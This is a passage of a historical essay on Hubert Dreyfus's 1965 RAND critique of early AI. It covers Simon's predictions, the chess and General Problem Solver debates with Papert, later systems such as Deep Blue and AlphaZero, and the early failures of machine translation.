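# Hubert Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" (1965): its arguments and claims

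## The RAND paper and the predictions it tested

Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* is a 90-page critique of early research on artificial intelligence (AI). The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, issued it in December 1965 as paper P-3244. Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that the field had stalled after some quick successes and that digital computers would never do much of what people do easily. According to Philip Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), the paper was the first detailed critique of AI published.

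In the early 1960s, Dreyfus was an assistant professor teaching theories of knowledge and perception. His students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete and that Marvin Minsky's group at MIT was about to build a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND, and through Stuart, RAND hired him as a consultant to assess its own AI research. The paper grew out of an informal talk he gave there in August 1964.

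Paul Armer, who brought Dreyfus to RAND, had expected an impartial review but received an attack. He held the paper back for a while, then decided that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs the paper criticizes most harshly, objected to its release, as Brey reports. RAND put a notice on the first page that the views were the author's own and that it reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff. Simon later dismissed Dreyfus's arguments as "garbage", according to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I.* (1985).

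In the summary, Dreyfus says that researchers had programmed computers to do some simple intelligent things and believed that harder intelligent activities differed only in complexity. They concluded that a program could reproduce any mental performance, but then ran into more trouble than they had expected. Dreyfus attributes the trouble to three human abilities that he thinks no analysis in the language of digital computers can include: fringe consciousness (background awareness of things one is not attending to), essence/accident discrimination (grasping which features of a problem matter before searching for a solution) and ambiguity tolerance (making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires). He also divides intelligent activity into four areas. He argues that programs can succeed in the two areas that require none of these abilities, but that significant progress in the other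 two must wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain is the only existing prototype.

All of this assumes that the field was in trouble, so Dreyfus begins by comparing what researchers had promised with what they had delivered. His test is modest. He asks how far a computer can play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns, while other philosophers were asking whether robots could love or be conscious.

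### Heuristics and search trees

A digital computer represents everything by discrete states, such as switches that are either open or closed, and changes those states step by step as its program directs. The obvious way to make one play a game is to have it list every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on. This produces a search tree, which grows very fast. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and hostile reply from MIT, Seymour Papert takes 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. With those averages, a tree six stages deep contains 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of moves in chess and about 118,000 in checkers.

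A program can stop searching at a shallow depth or follow only the moves that look promising. To pick out those moves it needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often helps but sometimes fails, so the program may discard the best move along with the bad ones. Researchers contrasted heuristic programs with algorithmic ones, which work through a problem exhaustively and guarantee an answer but soon become unwieldy on practical problems.

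Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw worked on heuristic programs at RAND and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In 1957 their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the reissue of a book he first published in 1972, Dreyfus (1992) quotes their example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change. But the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. Dreyfus was not much impressed by the Logic Theorist, and he points out in the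 RAND paper that the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had prepared the talk together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon told his audience that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and he made four predictions for the next ten years:

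1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

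Dreyfus copies these predictions faithfully but leaves out the passage that led up to them, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints at length. In it, Simon warns that successful heuristic programs are "still very few" and lists some of what existed. One machine played a decent game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. ILLIAC, the University of Illinois's computer, composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina that a competent judge had told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Simon was open about how little evidence he had, but he still extrapolated from it. In September 1958 he, Newell and Shaw wrote that existing programs needed "only moderate extrapolation" to reach the problem-solving power required.

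When Dreyfus wrote the paper, two of the predictions' ten years remained. He hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to measure "their vision against reality", and he noted in his later book that no one had marked the anniversary.

### The chess record

Dreyfus discusses the chess programs first, and he thought their history was a model for studying "the production of intellectual smog". In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon, reviewing it, announced, "we can beat a beginner". The next year Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 computer played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program of their own. They wrote that it was "not yet fully debugged", so they could not say much about its behaviour, but Dreyfus also quotes them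 as calling it "good in the opening". (His later book prints this phrase with an ellipsis in the middle, which the 1965 paper had left out.) Dreyfus found no detailed report of the program after that. It played five or six games badly, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

Dreyfus gives no source for the ten-year-old's game. Papert does not dispute the result, though he complains that the program still had bugs. Dreyfus concluded that no program could "play even amateur chess". That was reasonable given the evidence he had, but a new program at MIT beat him in 1967.

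Dreyfus's more serious accusation is that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their program was losing and other people inflated its reputation. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy conference that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game correctly "up to some point in the middle game". At the same conference Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". When Simon published on chess again, in October 1962, his article, according to Dreyfus, gave the impression that the championship was almost won.

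This part of the paper caused much of the anger. At a RAND meeting the following year, experts called the paper "sinister" and "dishonest", and Papert objected to anyone "crediting Dreyfus with any good". Papert's memo, circulated as a draft in January 1968, is at least as rude as the paper. But in its third chapter he addresses each accusation in turn, and readers can check much of what he says there.

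Papert quotes the next sentence from Wiener, which Dreyfus left out and in which Wiener grants that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener was contrasting chess programs with checkers programs, which he rated above a master until the end game. Dreyfus cut the quotation where it suited him. Even with the missing sentence, Wiener credited chess programs with more than any of them had shown. That may not count against AI researchers, though, because neither Wiener nor Scriven wrote such programs. On an earlier page, Dreyfus places Scriven among the philosophers out of touch with the actual work.

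Dreyfus's worst error concerns Simon's 1962 article, if Papert describes it correctly. Dreyfus says that Simon was "announcing a program" that would play highly creative chess end games. Papert replies that Simon reported experiments on a set of rules that guided people, not computers, in finding combinations in middle-game positions, and that he called the rules a "program" by analogy. Dreyfus also complains that Simon mentioned but did not emphasise a restriction to continuous checks, which reduces the number of moves to consider. Papert counts four places where Simon states it. Simon did conjecture that similar rules would work in a wider class of positions, which gave Dreyfus some basis for his reading, but that conjecture falls well short of a claim that the championship was near. In the later book Dreyfus kept the passage but changed "will play" to "played", which takes it further from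 what Papert describes.

The charge of silence is also weak. Three pages after making it, Dreyfus quotes a RAND report of February 1963 that rates the Los Alamos, Bernstein and Newell-Shaw-Simon programs as roughly equal in quality and calls that quality "mediocre". Papert reasonably asks how people who published that verdict four months after Simon's article can have been hiding their difficulties. Dreyfus credits the verdict to "Newell, Shaw, and Simon themselves", and Papert also treats it as joint work, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists the report under Newell alone. On the page after the quotation, Dreyfus praises Newell for "a candor rare in the field" in another report, of December 1962, on the unsolved problems of the chess program, the Logic Theorist and GPS. The remaining support for the charge is a gap of about four years in which, as far as Dreyfus could find, the team published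 nothing about its losses.

Dreyfus makes a similar slip in his account of GPS. He quotes a cautious statement by Newell and Simon that the program offered a good "first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. He then writes that "soon, however," Simon gave way to more enthusiastic claims, and quotes him saying that the mystery of intuition and judgment was beginning to dissolve. Simon may well have been too enthusiastic, but according to Dreyfus's own bibliography, the enthusiastic text came first, on 20 February 1961, and the cautious one followed on 20 April.

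### The ass's bridge

To show how researchers oversold their progress in mathematics, Dreyfus took a book review by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby wrote that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had discovered a new proof of the *pons asinorum*, or ass's bridge, which the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had failed to notice. Dreyfus looked the theorem up. It is one of the first in Euclid, and it states that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The supposedly new proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300. (Dreyfus makes mistakes of his own here. He writes "opposite angles" for base angles, and he calls it the first theorem in Euclidean geometry, although the proof depends on an earlier one.)

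Pappus gives a short proof, with no extra lines, that the angles opposite the equal sides of a triangle are equal. Given a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, he compares it with the same triangle read in the other direction, ACB. AB equals AC, the angle at A equals itself, and AC equals AB. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them are congruent, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. The proof still common in schools drops a perpendicular from A to the base and compares the two halves.

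Papert again restores what Dreyfus left out. Ashby had added that the proof was "so simple that it can be written in about three lines", so he was hardly presenting it as a deep result. Dreyfus was working from a manuscript Ashby had lent him, which may have differed from the text Papert used. If the wording was the same, Dreyfus also cut the end of Ashby's sentence, which says that the episode settled "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". Those words would have helped Dreyfus's case more than anything he quoted. Papert prints them and still calls Ashby's claim "very mild", which is hard to accept.

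No machine had found the proof. In 1956, at the Dartmouth College summer meeting that launched AI as a field, Minsky proposed heuristic rules for proving theorems in geometry. Nobody had yet written a program, so the participants tried the rules by hand and arrived at Pappus's proof. According to Papert, the story changed as people retold it. "Minsky's rules suggested" a proof became "a program generated" one, and then a computer had invented it. Gelernter later built Minsky's heuristics into a program, which by 1958 was proving harder theorems. One of them states that the line joining the midpoints of a trapezoid's diagonals, when extended, bisects the side it meets. Papert says that Gelernter never mentions the *pons asinorum*.

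That is awkward for Dreyfus, who cites Gelernter's work and repeats the legend he is mocking when he credits the program with "early success with theorems like the pons asinorum". Yet the episode supports his general complaint better than Papert allows. Within a few years, people were describing an exercise done on paper as a machine's discovery, and a distinguished scientist was drawing philosophical conclusions from it. This could have happened without anyone lying, and Dreyfus had no evidence for the "deliberate confusions" he wrote of in a 1967 essay. When he retold the story in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he softened the "triviality" of the proof to its "simplicity" and left the shortened quotations as they were.

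Papert also says that Dreyfus could not find a single leading figure in AI overselling its progress in mathematics. The RAND paper does contain something close. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be "proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". He did not misreport what his program had done, but this was a confident prediction from the person who had built it. Machines had proved no such theorems by the end of 1963.

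### What became of the predictions

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in November 1967 with no computer close to winning the chess championship. A few years later Dreyfus rated the strongest program "at best a class C amateur". The prediction came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match.

The prediction about an important new theorem had come true by November 2026 at the latest. Two earlier results are weaker candidates. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the approach and used the computer to work through the cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though the theorem's importance is debatable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company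 Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers whose importance is not in dispute. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Simon had predicted that a computer would make the discovery, whereas here a mathematician guided the approach for much of the way, though Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish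 line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, the field in which Gelernter had expected results by 1963.

Nobody can determine when, if ever, the prediction about music came true, because Simon named no critics and gave no measure of "considerable" value. By his own account, one judge already thought well of ILLIAC's counterpoint in 1957. Dreyfus never tested the prediction; he reviews no music programs in the RAND paper, and he drops music from the list of predictions in his later book.

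Simon continued to defend the idea behind his prediction about psychology. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs which simulate human thought are psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. They add that almost anyone but Simon would consider this a bold claim, and that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the 1957 speech. Cognitive science did adopt the approach. Brey describes the field as growing in the 1970s and 1980s out of work by AI researchers, psychologists, philosophers and linguists. But most theories in psychology did not take the form of programs by 1967, and they probably have not since.

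## Chess and problem solving: fringe consciousness and insight

Dreyfus thought the disappointments had a common cause. In his account, programs did well on games and problems that a machine can handle by counting out, his term for working through explicit alternatives one after another. They did badly where people do something else before counting out. He says people draw on fringe consciousness when they play chess, and when they solve problems they use insight, a term he took from the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer.

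### Checkers to a depth of twenty

Dreyfus's first evidence is the contrast between checkers and chess programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, while the chess programs remained poor. Dreyfus attributes the difference to the size of the search trees. In checkers there are only two kinds of move, captures are compulsory and pieces block each other, so "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Chess has too many possibilities to search exhaustively to that depth.

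The claim about checkers is far wrong. With Papert's average of 7 legal moves, twenty stages of checkers produce 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Papert allows that Dreyfus may have meant "as many as twenty" as an upper limit that only a few lines reach. A long series of forced moves can go that deep, but chess has forced series too, so on that reading the remark does not distinguish checkers from chess.

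By Papert's averages, the 729 million sequences that take a program six moves ahead in chess would take it between ten and eleven moves ahead in checkers, where ten moves produce 282 million sequences and eleven produce about 2 billion. This probably helps to explain why checkers programs improved first. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, while nobody has solved chess. Dreyfus accepts that the difference between the games is one of degree but says that in practice it becomes one of kind, because the number of sequences grows exponentially and overwhelms the program. When this happens depends on the computer, and Papert complains that Dreyfus never asks what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

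### The undefended Rook

The usual remedy for exponential growth is a heuristic that picks out promising moves. In 1955 Newell suggested that a chess program should occasionally, at random, look for combinations that sacrifice the queen. Dreyfus objects that the program should look for them when a sacrifice would be relevant, and that no one had found a heuristic for recognising such positions. Simon expected to find better heuristics by studying chess players. He and Newell used protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud as they work. In one, a player remarks, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", meaning a rook, and then works out that after a pawn push, if the bishop retreats, the queen can give check and win the rook.

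The second part is counting out. Dreyfus is more interested in the first part, which he calls zeroing in, where the player simply notices the rook. He says this cannot have come from checking the pieces one by one, because Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers "considerably less than 100 positions" in analysing a move, and the player needs most of those to work out what to do about the rook.

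This is a weak argument. The player imagines those positions arising after various moves, but can see that a piece has no defender without imagining any moves. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and a short routine can check them all. Papert points out that a chess program has to examine every piece anyway, if only to decide which moves are plausible. Dreyfus does have harder cases, such as players saying "he looks weak over here", which a check for undefended pieces does not capture.

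Dreyfus explains how a player could notice such things without a search by borrowing the psychologist William James's idea of the "fringes of consciousness". A person may become aware of a clock's ticking only when it stops, and someone looking for a friend in a crowd is vaguely aware of the other faces. The person makes no positive use of the background in either case, so Dreyfus adds the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea that what we notice marginally changes how the object of our attention looks. For example, the front of a house looks thicker than a mere facade to someone who knows the house. Dreyfus says that cues from all over the board similarly make one part of it look promising or dangerous to an experienced player, who never considers the cues one at a time.

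Simon could answer that the player does count out, but quickly and unconsciously, until he reaches the rook. Dreyfus asks why this unconscious counting, if it is fast and accurate, stops at the rook instead of continuing until it finds the best move. If it is inadequate, he asks what the player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. Dreyfus concludes that the player must be doing something of a different kind before the counting begins.

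He may be right about that, but it does not follow that a program could not do it. A quick, unreliable method can usefully choose candidates for a slow, careful one. Chess programs already did this with what Papert calls a plausible move generator, which selected moves before the search began. In a note, he compares it to zeroing in, but warns readers not to take the analogy too literally. Papert also objects to using introspection as evidence about mechanisms. He says that when he looks at a clear blue sky, he sees no sign of the separate receptors in his retina. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Simon, who relied on players' accounts of their own thinking.

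### Betting on horses

Unlike chess, Dreyfus's next example, betting at a racetrack, has no fixed set of pieces and rules. A bettor usually goes by the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus grants that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A machine that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that excluded some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Choosing extra facts at random does not help, because someone would first have to list the facts, or the kinds of fact, to choose from, and Dreyfus thinks this list has no end. People manage, he says, because they can keep "this infinity of facts" on the fringes of consciousness.

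Papert agrees that no finite machine could examine an infinite number of facts. But people miss relevant facts too, and anyone will sometimes do worse than somebody who is better informed. He says Dreyfus compares the machine with a person who never overlooks anything, and calls this the "superhuman human fallacy".

Papert is right about the argument as Dreyfus states it. A bettor who has never heard of the allergy cannot have it on the fringes of consciousness. But Papert does not address a better version of the problem. A bettor who overhears somebody mention goldenrod and the horse's allergy sees at once that this matters, without having kept a list of things to listen for. Programs of the 1960s had no general way of doing this. Today's language models often can, also without being given a list.

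### The General Problem Solver and its mismatches

Dreyfus makes a similar argument about problem solving. He takes the Logic Theorist's defeat by Wang's program as evidence that heuristics are a handicap on simple formal problems. But the two programs had different purposes. In his later book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus quotes Newell, Shaw and Simon as saying that they were not interested in methods that guarantee a solution. They wanted to understand how a mathematician can prove a theorem without knowing at the start how to do it. Wang's result does not show that they had misunderstood how mathematicians do this. The result is also slightly awkward for Dreyfus, since Wang's program did better without any insight.

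GPS is a better test, because Newell and Simon compared its steps directly with a person's. They asked both to turn one logical formula into another using twelve fixed rules. They found that the machine trace, the record of the program's steps, matched the person's protocol with five exceptions. Dreyfus examines two of them.

The first exception concerns rule 8, which allows someone who has "A and B" to take either A alone or B alone. The person considered both options together, while GPS took them up separately, in two cycles. Newell and Simon suggested that the person might have gone through the same two cycles covertly and reported the results together, which they called "an example of parallel processing". Dreyfus thinks it more likely that the person saw that the two halves of the formula were equivalent for this purpose. Neither side had evidence of what the person was doing silently.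 According to Dreyfus, when someone asked Simon about his and Newell's explanation at a 1968 lecture, Simon said that he did not believe parallel processing played a role in thinking and could not remember ever having thought it did.

The second exception is more interesting. Rule 6 exchanges "if A then B" for "not A, or B", and works in both directions. The trace that Dreyfus reprints in 1972 makes it possible to follow what happened:

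1. The starting formula was "if R then not P, and if not R then Q".
2. Applying rule 6 to both halves gave "not R or not P, and R or Q".
3. The next rule needed R to have the same sign in both halves, and here it did not.
4. GPS applied rule 6 to the right half again, which turned it back into "if not R then Q".

The person also thought of rule 6 at this point but used it differently, saying, "I should have used rule 6 on the left-hand side". This leads to the same formula that GPS reached, but the person had recognised that using the rule again would only undo the earlier step, and went back to correct that step.

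Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in GPS corresponded to this. They proposed giving the program "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus compares them to the ancient astronomers who added epicycles to save a failing theory of the planets. He says that the person must have checked past steps very selectively, because a program that rechecked all of them at each stage would be hopelessly slow. He is wrong about the difficulty, because a program can store each formula it has produced and look up whether a new one is already there. Papert says that Dreyfus ignores hash coding, a storage method that lets a computer find an item without reading through the whole list. But while such a routine would make GPS avoid the repetition, it would not show that the person had avoided it in the same way, and Newell and Simon were claiming to explain how people think.

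### Who decides what is essential?

Newell, Shaw and Simon also described a planning program, which simplified a problem before trying to solve it. They sorted the twelve rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to a formula, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program removed the details that only the inessential rules affect, such as the order of the letters, and solved the simpler problem that remained. Each step of that solution then became a smaller problem to solve in full detail.

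Dreyfus points out that the programmers had separated the essential operations from the inessential ones themselves before the program ran. This step required insight, which for Wertheimer meant seeing the structure of a problem beneath its surface. Dreyfus then asks how a program could make the distinction itself. According to Minsky, Simon's group hoped to set GPS the problem of improving its own operation. But a program that wrote plans would also need to distinguish essential from inessential operations. If another program supplied that distinction, that program would need one too, and so on without end, unless a programmer stepped in.

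Dreyfus argues that people avoid this regress because they have needs. Someone may feel dissatisfied without knowing what is wrong, and find out what they needed only when something relieves the feeling. The goal becomes definite as they work on the problem, so they do not need to define it in advance.

Papert replies that people can recognise what is essential only if they know enough about the subject. He asks whether a chess program plays badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer". He says it would be fairer to compare the program with a human beginner, whom it would beat. He also applies the point to Dreyfus, who had complained that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. The delay came from a slow electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it was easy to program. Papert says Dreyfus mistook an accidental feature of the experiment for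 an essential one because he did not know enough about it.

Papert is probably right that knowledge matters, but this does not fully answer the regress, because a program also has to acquire the knowledge and apply the right part of it. Dreyfus had already denied that a machine could learn the distinction, arguing that nobody can learn from experience without first having some sense of what is relevant. His mistake was to assume that this sense must come either from a programmer or from another planning program. A program can start with a poor way of choosing and adjust it according to the results. Nobody had done this for GPS. In 1967 George Ernst and Newell retired the program's code and wrote that its size and elaborate data structures quickly used up the computer's memory.

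### Dreyfus against MacHack

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a page of game records on Chessgames, lists it as a win for the program in 37 moves. Papert, who says that he arranged the match, wrote that the program "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus, but the Chessprogramming wiki quotes Simon as calling the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers".

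MacHack played at an amateur level. According to a report reprinted by the chess blog Chess for All Ages (2017), it scored half a point from five games in a January 1967 tournament, and the reporter rated it a beginner. It later improved. ChessBase, a chess software company and news site, says that it beat a player rated 1500 that year, and that its best tournament results were a draw against a player rated 1880 and a win over one rated 1720.

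A computing newsletter, SIGART, printed the moves of Dreyfus's game alongside his remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. Papert doubted that Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known a good program was coming. The argument continued for thirty years. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, describe a television appearance the day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read out the passage from the RAND paper and added that he had said from the beginning that computers could, in principle, play world-champion chess.

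Dreyfus was right about the sentence. It begins with "still" and ends with the remark that the championship was "only two years away", so it describes the state of the field at the time. But elsewhere in the RAND paper he claims more than he remembered. On page 67 he argues that heuristics will always discard some winning combinations, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he calls this "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate every line of play to the end. No real machine could do this, since there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, according to an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that Martin and Williams cite.

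Any practical program would therefore need heuristics, and on pages 73 and 74 Dreyfus argues that heuristic programs also have a limit. To judge a position, a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a forced checkmate is possible, and at some point these depend on which pieces are in danger. The program will play crudely if the programmer cuts the definition short, and otherwise it will loop and be unable to play at all. Dreyfus says the limit then becomes "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

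Papert answers that programmers use definitions of this kind all the time. The factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the calculation ends because the factorial of 0 is 1. A chess program can likewise look a certain number of moves ahead and use a rough measure of danger for the positions it reaches. Dreyfus would say this makes its play crude, but he admits he does not know how complete the definition must be for good or even mediocre play.

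Martin and Williams conclude that when Dreyfus called chess "uncomputable", he did not mean that computers would never play it well. This seems too generous. He did not say how well a program might eventually play, but he expected programs to stop improving. In *What Computers Can't Do* he wrote that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that this was what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

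### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov cannot have been doing anything similar, which supports Dreyfus's description of human players. But Deep Blue's win counts heavily against his view that exponential growth would hold programs back. Deep Blue still faced that growth, but it was fast enough, and evaluated positions well enough, to beat the world champion. Dreyfus had allowed in 1965 that only experiment could show how far faster machines might go, but he guessed that the boundary was near.

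Martin and Williams think that search only partly explains Deep Blue's success. The machine also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of these games came up, it took into account which moves the earlier players had chosen and how their games had ended, and it sometimes used this record to choose a move without any search. They argue that Dreyfus, who thought experts could not put their know-how into rules, missed the possibility that a machine could use a record of their moves instead. This is a good point, but it explains only part of Deep Blue's success, because exact positions recur mostly in the opening and the machine had to rely on search after that.

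DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, is a more direct test of Dreyfus's explanation. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no human games or advice about good moves. It played itself millions of times and used the results to adjust the settings of a neural network, a large mathematical function. The network takes in the whole board, estimates who will win, and gives each legal move a probability. A search then concentrates on the moves the network rates highly. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, a leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6, and drew the rest.

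This is quite close to what Dreyfus described. Something that depends on the whole board picks out the promising moves, and then counting out begins. He was also right to doubt that programmers could produce this ability by asking experts for their rules. But AlphaZero runs on digital computers, which he thought could not do this, and it learned what to look for without anyone sorting the moves into essential and inessential. That answers his regress for chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning, but not for someone who is dissatisfied and does not yet know what they want.

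## Translation and pattern recognition: ambiguity tolerance and typical cases

The rules of chess define the pieces and their moves, but in translation, Dreyfus writes, "even the elements to be manipulated are not clear", because a word's meaning depends on the words around it and on what the speaker is trying to do. Recognizing faces and handwriting poses a similar difficulty. He thought digital computers had failed more clearly at these tasks than at games, and the results as of 1965 supported him.

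### Onions and bows

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The demonstration made the front pages, and Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* says it raised expectations of high-quality translation in the near future. Dreyfus cites a different early success from the same year, the first mechanical dictionary, which Anthony Oettinger produced at Harvard. A mechanical dictionary looks up each word separately and prints the equivalents one after another. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation research. Dreyfus calls the result "the most unequivocal failure" in AI.

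Dreyfus takes several of his gloomiest quotations from Oettinger's *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* (1963). Oettinger wrote that no one had solved the problem of choosing the right equivalent from context, and that the outlook was "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic high-quality translation. But he also reported "considerable but unspectacular progress", which Dreyfus does not mention. Oettinger's group had cut its English grammar from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while making it somewhat more powerful. He had given up on machines that translate without human help, but he still saw value in the research and thought that a specialist could use the rough output of a mechanical dictionary to decide which foreign papers deserved a proper translation.

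ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that the National Academy of Sciences set up to advise the government agencies funding machine translation, soon reached a similar conclusion. It found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" without human editing, and that none was in immediate prospect. Oettinger sat on the committee, so this is not wholly independent support for Dreyfus, but the committee had better evidence than he did. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output improved these figures, but when the Georgetown project tried it, the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

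ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. In a list of plants, between peas and pine, two of the systems gave "onion/bow", because the Russian word can mean either. Another translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and one rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". By 1967, only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects (Nelson 1967).

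### The box in the pen

Anyone who reads "onion/bow" in a list of plants picks the onion at once. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, argued that programs would never make such choices reliably. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he imagines a story about a boy called Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, though the story doesn't mention sizes.

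Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, had suggested that a word's meaning becomes clear if one looks at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know a good deal about the world. A program that relies on neighbouring words might use "inkstand" to correctly translate "pen" into French as *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand". It would then wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". A programmer could add a special rule for the toy box, but the rule would fail on the next example. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" means in his story.

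Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He said this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Dreyfus adopts this argument and adds that even if the facts were finite and a machine could store them all, neither a machine nor a person could search such a long list to interpret a sentence.

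Dreyfus leaves out the example Bar-Hillel uses to explain how people can know an infinity of facts. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts from one number with a little arithmetic rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel grants that a machine might be capable of the same inferences, though nobody had yet proposed a serious way of making it draw them when a person would. Infinity is therefore not the obstacle, since the machine need not search an endless list. The remaining problem, which was hard enough in 1960, is to bring up the right fact at the right moment, in this case the size of a toy box.

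Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. He estimated that a Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. Even if a program reduced these to about eighty, the few words still ambiguous would be the difficult ones, and he thought some would defeat "every conceivable effort". Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach that of qualified human translators". He wanted researchers to stop waiting for a perfect machine and find the best way to combine a machine with a human editor.

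### "Stand near me"

Dreyfus also argues that even if only a few facts mattered, a computer would need strict rules to get from them to a meaning, and that people do not follow strict rules when they use language. He quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that many of our concepts have no real definition, and that supposing they must have one is like supposing that children playing with a ball are always following the strict rules of some game.

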